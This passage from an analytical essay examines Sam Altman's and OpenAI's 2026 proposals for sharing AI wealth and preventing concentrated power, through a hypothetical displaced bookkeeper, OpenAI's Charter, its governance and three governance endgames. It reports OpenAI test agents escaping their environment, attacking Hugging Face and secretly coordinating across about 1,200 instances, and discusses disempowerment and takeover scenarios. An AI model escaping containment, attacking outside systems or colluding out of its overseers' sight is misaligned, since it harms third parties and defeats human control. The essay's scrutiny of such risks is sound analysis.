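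Compute is the most unusual of the three forms of wealth. An allowance of it would work much like income if people could rent it out to businesses. Otherwise, it would help those who have a use for a lot of AI and do little for a retired person behind on the rent. If AI prices keep falling as fast as Altman says, an allowance set as a fixed quantity would lose nine-tenths of its resale value every year, while a fixed share of the world's compute would hold its value far better.

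Of these ideas, only the compute budget would reach people outside the US. The American Equity Fund would pay American citizens, and the 2026 wealth funds are also for Americans. At the seminar, Jenny Xiao asked about poorer countries, which have often caught up by selling cheap labor. Altman said that the world would eventually need a global solution and that the US could perhaps try out policies first. Gale expected the leading countries to pull further ahead in the meantime.

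A compute allowance has value only as long as the company running the data center honors it, whereas people can spend dollars anywhere and sell shares to anyone. The company would also decide which models the allowance covers and what people may do with them.

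## Who would hold power

Suppose Altman's proposals work. Ana, a bookkeeper, has lost her job to AI, but she gets a dividend of $5,000 a month and a free AI assistant that gives better advice than any lawyer or doctor she could afford before. She is better off than when she worked. But Congress can cut the dividend, and the company that runs the assistant can change its terms or close her account. Altman's fifth premise, that power must not be concentrated among a few people, is about people in her position.

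"Sharing AI" can mean giving Ana any of four things:

| What people share | What Ana would have | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A monthly payment | The legislature that sets it |
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies | Hard to take away, though new shares can dilute hers |
| Access | An assistant she uses on someone else's terms | The company that runs it |
| Control | A say in what AI systems do, who may use them and on what terms | Whoever can change the rules that give her a say |

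Ana has income and access. She could also own shares, but they would give her no control if they carried no votes. In 2021 Altman did not settle who would vote the shares in his fund. She could also have some control over a company she doesn't own. Most Americans own no part of their electric company, for example, but state commissions regulate what private utilities can charge.

### When nobody needs your work

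Ana might not mind depending on Congress and a company if both had strong reasons to treat her well. In the past, governments and companies had such reasons, because governments needed workers to tax and companies needed them to produce. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI would remove those reasons. In their account, companies automate from the bottom up, until AI outdoes even exceptional people and nobody can rise through talent. Capital, resources and control over AI then matter far more than people, and powerful actors gain by breaking the social contract. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. In an earlier version, Drago compared AGI to coal and oil because only very wealthy actors could develop it and a few would control it.

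Suppose an economy produces 100 and would lose 60 if every worker went on strike. AI then raises output tenfold to 1,000, but a general strike would now reduce output by only 5, so workers can threaten just a twelfth of the loss they could before. If growth comes from replacing workers, premise 1 makes premise 5 harder to satisfy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning from the economy to governments and culture. It argues that all three serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose influence without a coup or an AI rebellion. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in another, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on shaping the law. Ana could still vote, but a government with automated police would no longer have to worry that officers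 might refuse to help it ignore the result.

Pensioners are a counterexample. They can't strike, yet democracies pay them for decades, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. So people can keep their share after others stop needing their work, at least where strong institutions exist before the money arrives. Drago and Laine themselves deny that the curse is inevitable. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the system to last, and Ana's country might have few such workers left.

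In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that a very rich world would choose to treat its poorer members rather well, though nothing would force the elite to do so. Ana has only income and access, so she has to hope he is right about the elite's generosity.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI made its main promise about power in its 2018 Charter, where it commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" and says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. OpenAI doesn't say who judges what counts as "unduly". Because the promise concerns uses of AI, it would clearly rule out helping a general plan a coup, but it may not limit the power that OpenAI gains by becoming the company everyone depends on.

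The most concrete commitment in OpenAI's Charter is to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The aim is to prevent a race that leaves no time for safety. But if OpenAI kept the pledge, two leading projects would in effect become one, which would reduce racing but concentrate power.

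The pledge in OpenAI's Charter may soon be triggered. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A rival a year behind would then pass the Charter's two-year test. OpenAI could still reply that it is ahead or that the rival isn't value-aligned, and it would judge both points itself. The Charter was on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it still there in September, with the pledge intact.

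In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described one future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and another in which people hold power in a decentralized way. Altman promised that OpenAI would resist the first. He also wrote that giving everyone access to AI isn't enough, and that key decisions about it should be made through democratic processes, not by the labs alone. This is OpenAI's clearest acknowledgment that Ana needs some control as well as an assistant. But Altman doesn't say which decisions are key, who would vote on them, or what OpenAI would do if it lost the vote.

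Altman also reserves the right to change the principles, and promises only to be open about when, how and why he does so. He can imagine trading some of users' empowerment for more resilience, which might mean restricting Ana's assistant so that nobody can use one like it to design a pathogen. The principles don't include the pledge to assist a rival. Altman says only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers before going further.

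Two months later, Altman and Pachocki wrote that a small number of institutions should not control most of AI's capability and benefits. But none of the three goals in their plan limits OpenAI's power. One, a personal AGI for everyone, would give people access to AI. Another, an automated AI researcher, would at first belong to OpenAI alone. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, so whoever had the best automated researcher could pull further ahead. They do want an international organization through which the world could slow development when necessary.

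They compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The history supports a stronger conclusion than theirs, because many farmers gained ownership and control of their power supply as well as access to it. Private utilities found most farms unprofitable to connect, and from the mid-1930s much of the countryside got its power from cooperatives whose customers owned them and elected their boards.

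By November Altman was more concerned that people could lose control to AI itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose that the leading labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

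Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the proposal doesn't yet bind anyone. It would also do little for Ana, because people would still be in control of the future if five executives each directed a perfectly obedient superintelligence and she had no control at all.

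### Who could enforce the promises

Ana couldn't easily sue OpenAI for ignoring any of the 2026 statements, since they are not contracts. The Charter has had some legal backing since OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Until then, a nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit kept certain powers over it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, one requires the company to adopt the Charter as its principles for pursuing its mission. The attorneys general could try to enforce that requirement, but a breach would be hard to prove because the Charter uses vague words like "unduly".

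On paper, the nonprofit has a lot of power over the company. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell major assets. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay and had met no resistance.

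Nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September, Kolter was the only exception, and OpenAI had until late October to name a second. If the company abused its power, most of the people with authority to remove its directors would be those directors themselves. The review also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

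Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a major loss for the public, so its assessment was unlikely to be lenient, and some of its complaints are really about how little OpenAI discloses. But there is good reason for its concern about oversight. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. By September, OpenAI had not revealed whether the committee knew about earlier escapes.

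Better safety oversight would still leave Ana exposed. The committee's special authority covers "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets those words. A decision to end free accounts, or to sell the best models only to governments, would probably count as ordinary business. The restructuring also removed a profit cap that had limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. The nonprofit did get a stake now worth close to $200 billion, which could pay for a great deal of sharing, though mostly of income.

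### Competition, cheap tools and fear

Altman's critics mostly complain that he offers people access to AI and calls it power. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that the principles he outlined in April leave out "a pluralistic landscape of competing providers". OpenAI could therefore remain the central provider and still present itself as decentralizing power.

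Alex Komoroske, a former Google product director, makes a more specific criticism in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*. He accepts that high costs may leave only a few companies able to build the models. But he worries about the same companies also storing what their assistants learn about each user, because "whoever controls your context controls you". He wants people to own those memories and be able to take them to another provider. Ana could then leave a company that mistreated her without losing years of notes on her health and finances, though this wouldn't help her if every provider turned her away.

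Mowshowitz asks why, given history, anyone would expect "a voluntary diffusion of power". He complains that Altman leaves the hard questions to "society", including who decides what people collectively want. He also suggests the best excuse for Altman's vagueness, which is that some choices will force people to give up things they hold sacred, and anyone who names those choices early will be attacked for it. People could make those choices later, when the world is richer and they have superintelligent help. But waiting raises the commitment problem again, because Ana will probably have less bargaining power by then.

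Altman has since answered part of the criticism. In the November post, he and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". In October he told Cheeky Pint that he would prefer "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to a single vastly smarter one (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). He argued that society is robust because many people keep each other in check.

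Competition would protect Ana from a company that raised its prices or spied on her. But a trillion AIs running in four companies' data centers still have only four owners. The AIs might not check each other either. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined in. Competition also gives each lab a reason not to slow down, which is why Altman and Brockman want shared limits.

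His other hope is that cheap tools will make individuals more independent. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 interview he predicted the greatest small-business boom anyone has seen. If Ana started a business, she would have an income that Congress doesn't set, though the business would still depend on her AI assistant. She would be safer with an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, because no company can switch it off. OpenAI released two of these in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed. It has a serious reason to, since nobody can take back a downloaded model that turns out to help people build weapons.

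Even if Ana fully controlled her AI model, some inequalities would remain. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all*, a response to Altman's *Three Observations*, argued that imbalances of power can persist when nearly everyone has access to enormous intellectual ability. Ana's landlord would still own her building even if they both had a brilliant AI lawyer.

In the August interview, Altman also warned that fear of losing control of AI could itself concentrate power, because people who want to protect the world may decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a jab at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wants more government regulation. Altman has a point, because governments have often kept powers they took in an emergency. But the argument is convenient for a company that wants to avoid regulation. A law that sent inspectors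 into OpenAI would reduce the freedom of one of the few companies that already hold this power, and it might increase Ana's freedom. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies are already deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

Altman accepts some oversight. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared safety standards in September. So his disagreement with Amodei may be mostly about how much authority to give the overseers, and he has been vague about that too.

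### Three endgames

Altman came closest to saying who should hold power at a staff meeting in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) gives his three scenarios:

- An international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks every leading lab.
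- The main labs merge or pool their research in one international consortium. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
- One company builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

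Altman favored the inspection agency and called the single-company outcome "terrible". His preference fits premise 5 best, because Ana could still choose between companies. With a merged lab, she would have no other company to choose, although many governments might have a say in running it.

But an agency like the IAEA would only partly solve her problem. The IAEA checks what countries do with nuclear material, but it doesn't decide who gets electricity or what it costs. An AI agency with a similar job wouldn't decide whether Ana keeps her assistant. It would also depend on governments' support. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. An agency strong enough to force a lab to stop would itself hold a great deal of power, and someone would have to control it.

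Altman hoped to settle on a direction within a year, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting. He also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. That position is hard to reconcile with the pledge in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing and help a rival. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, but Huxiu describes them as divided over whether it should test models itself or leave testing to outsiders.
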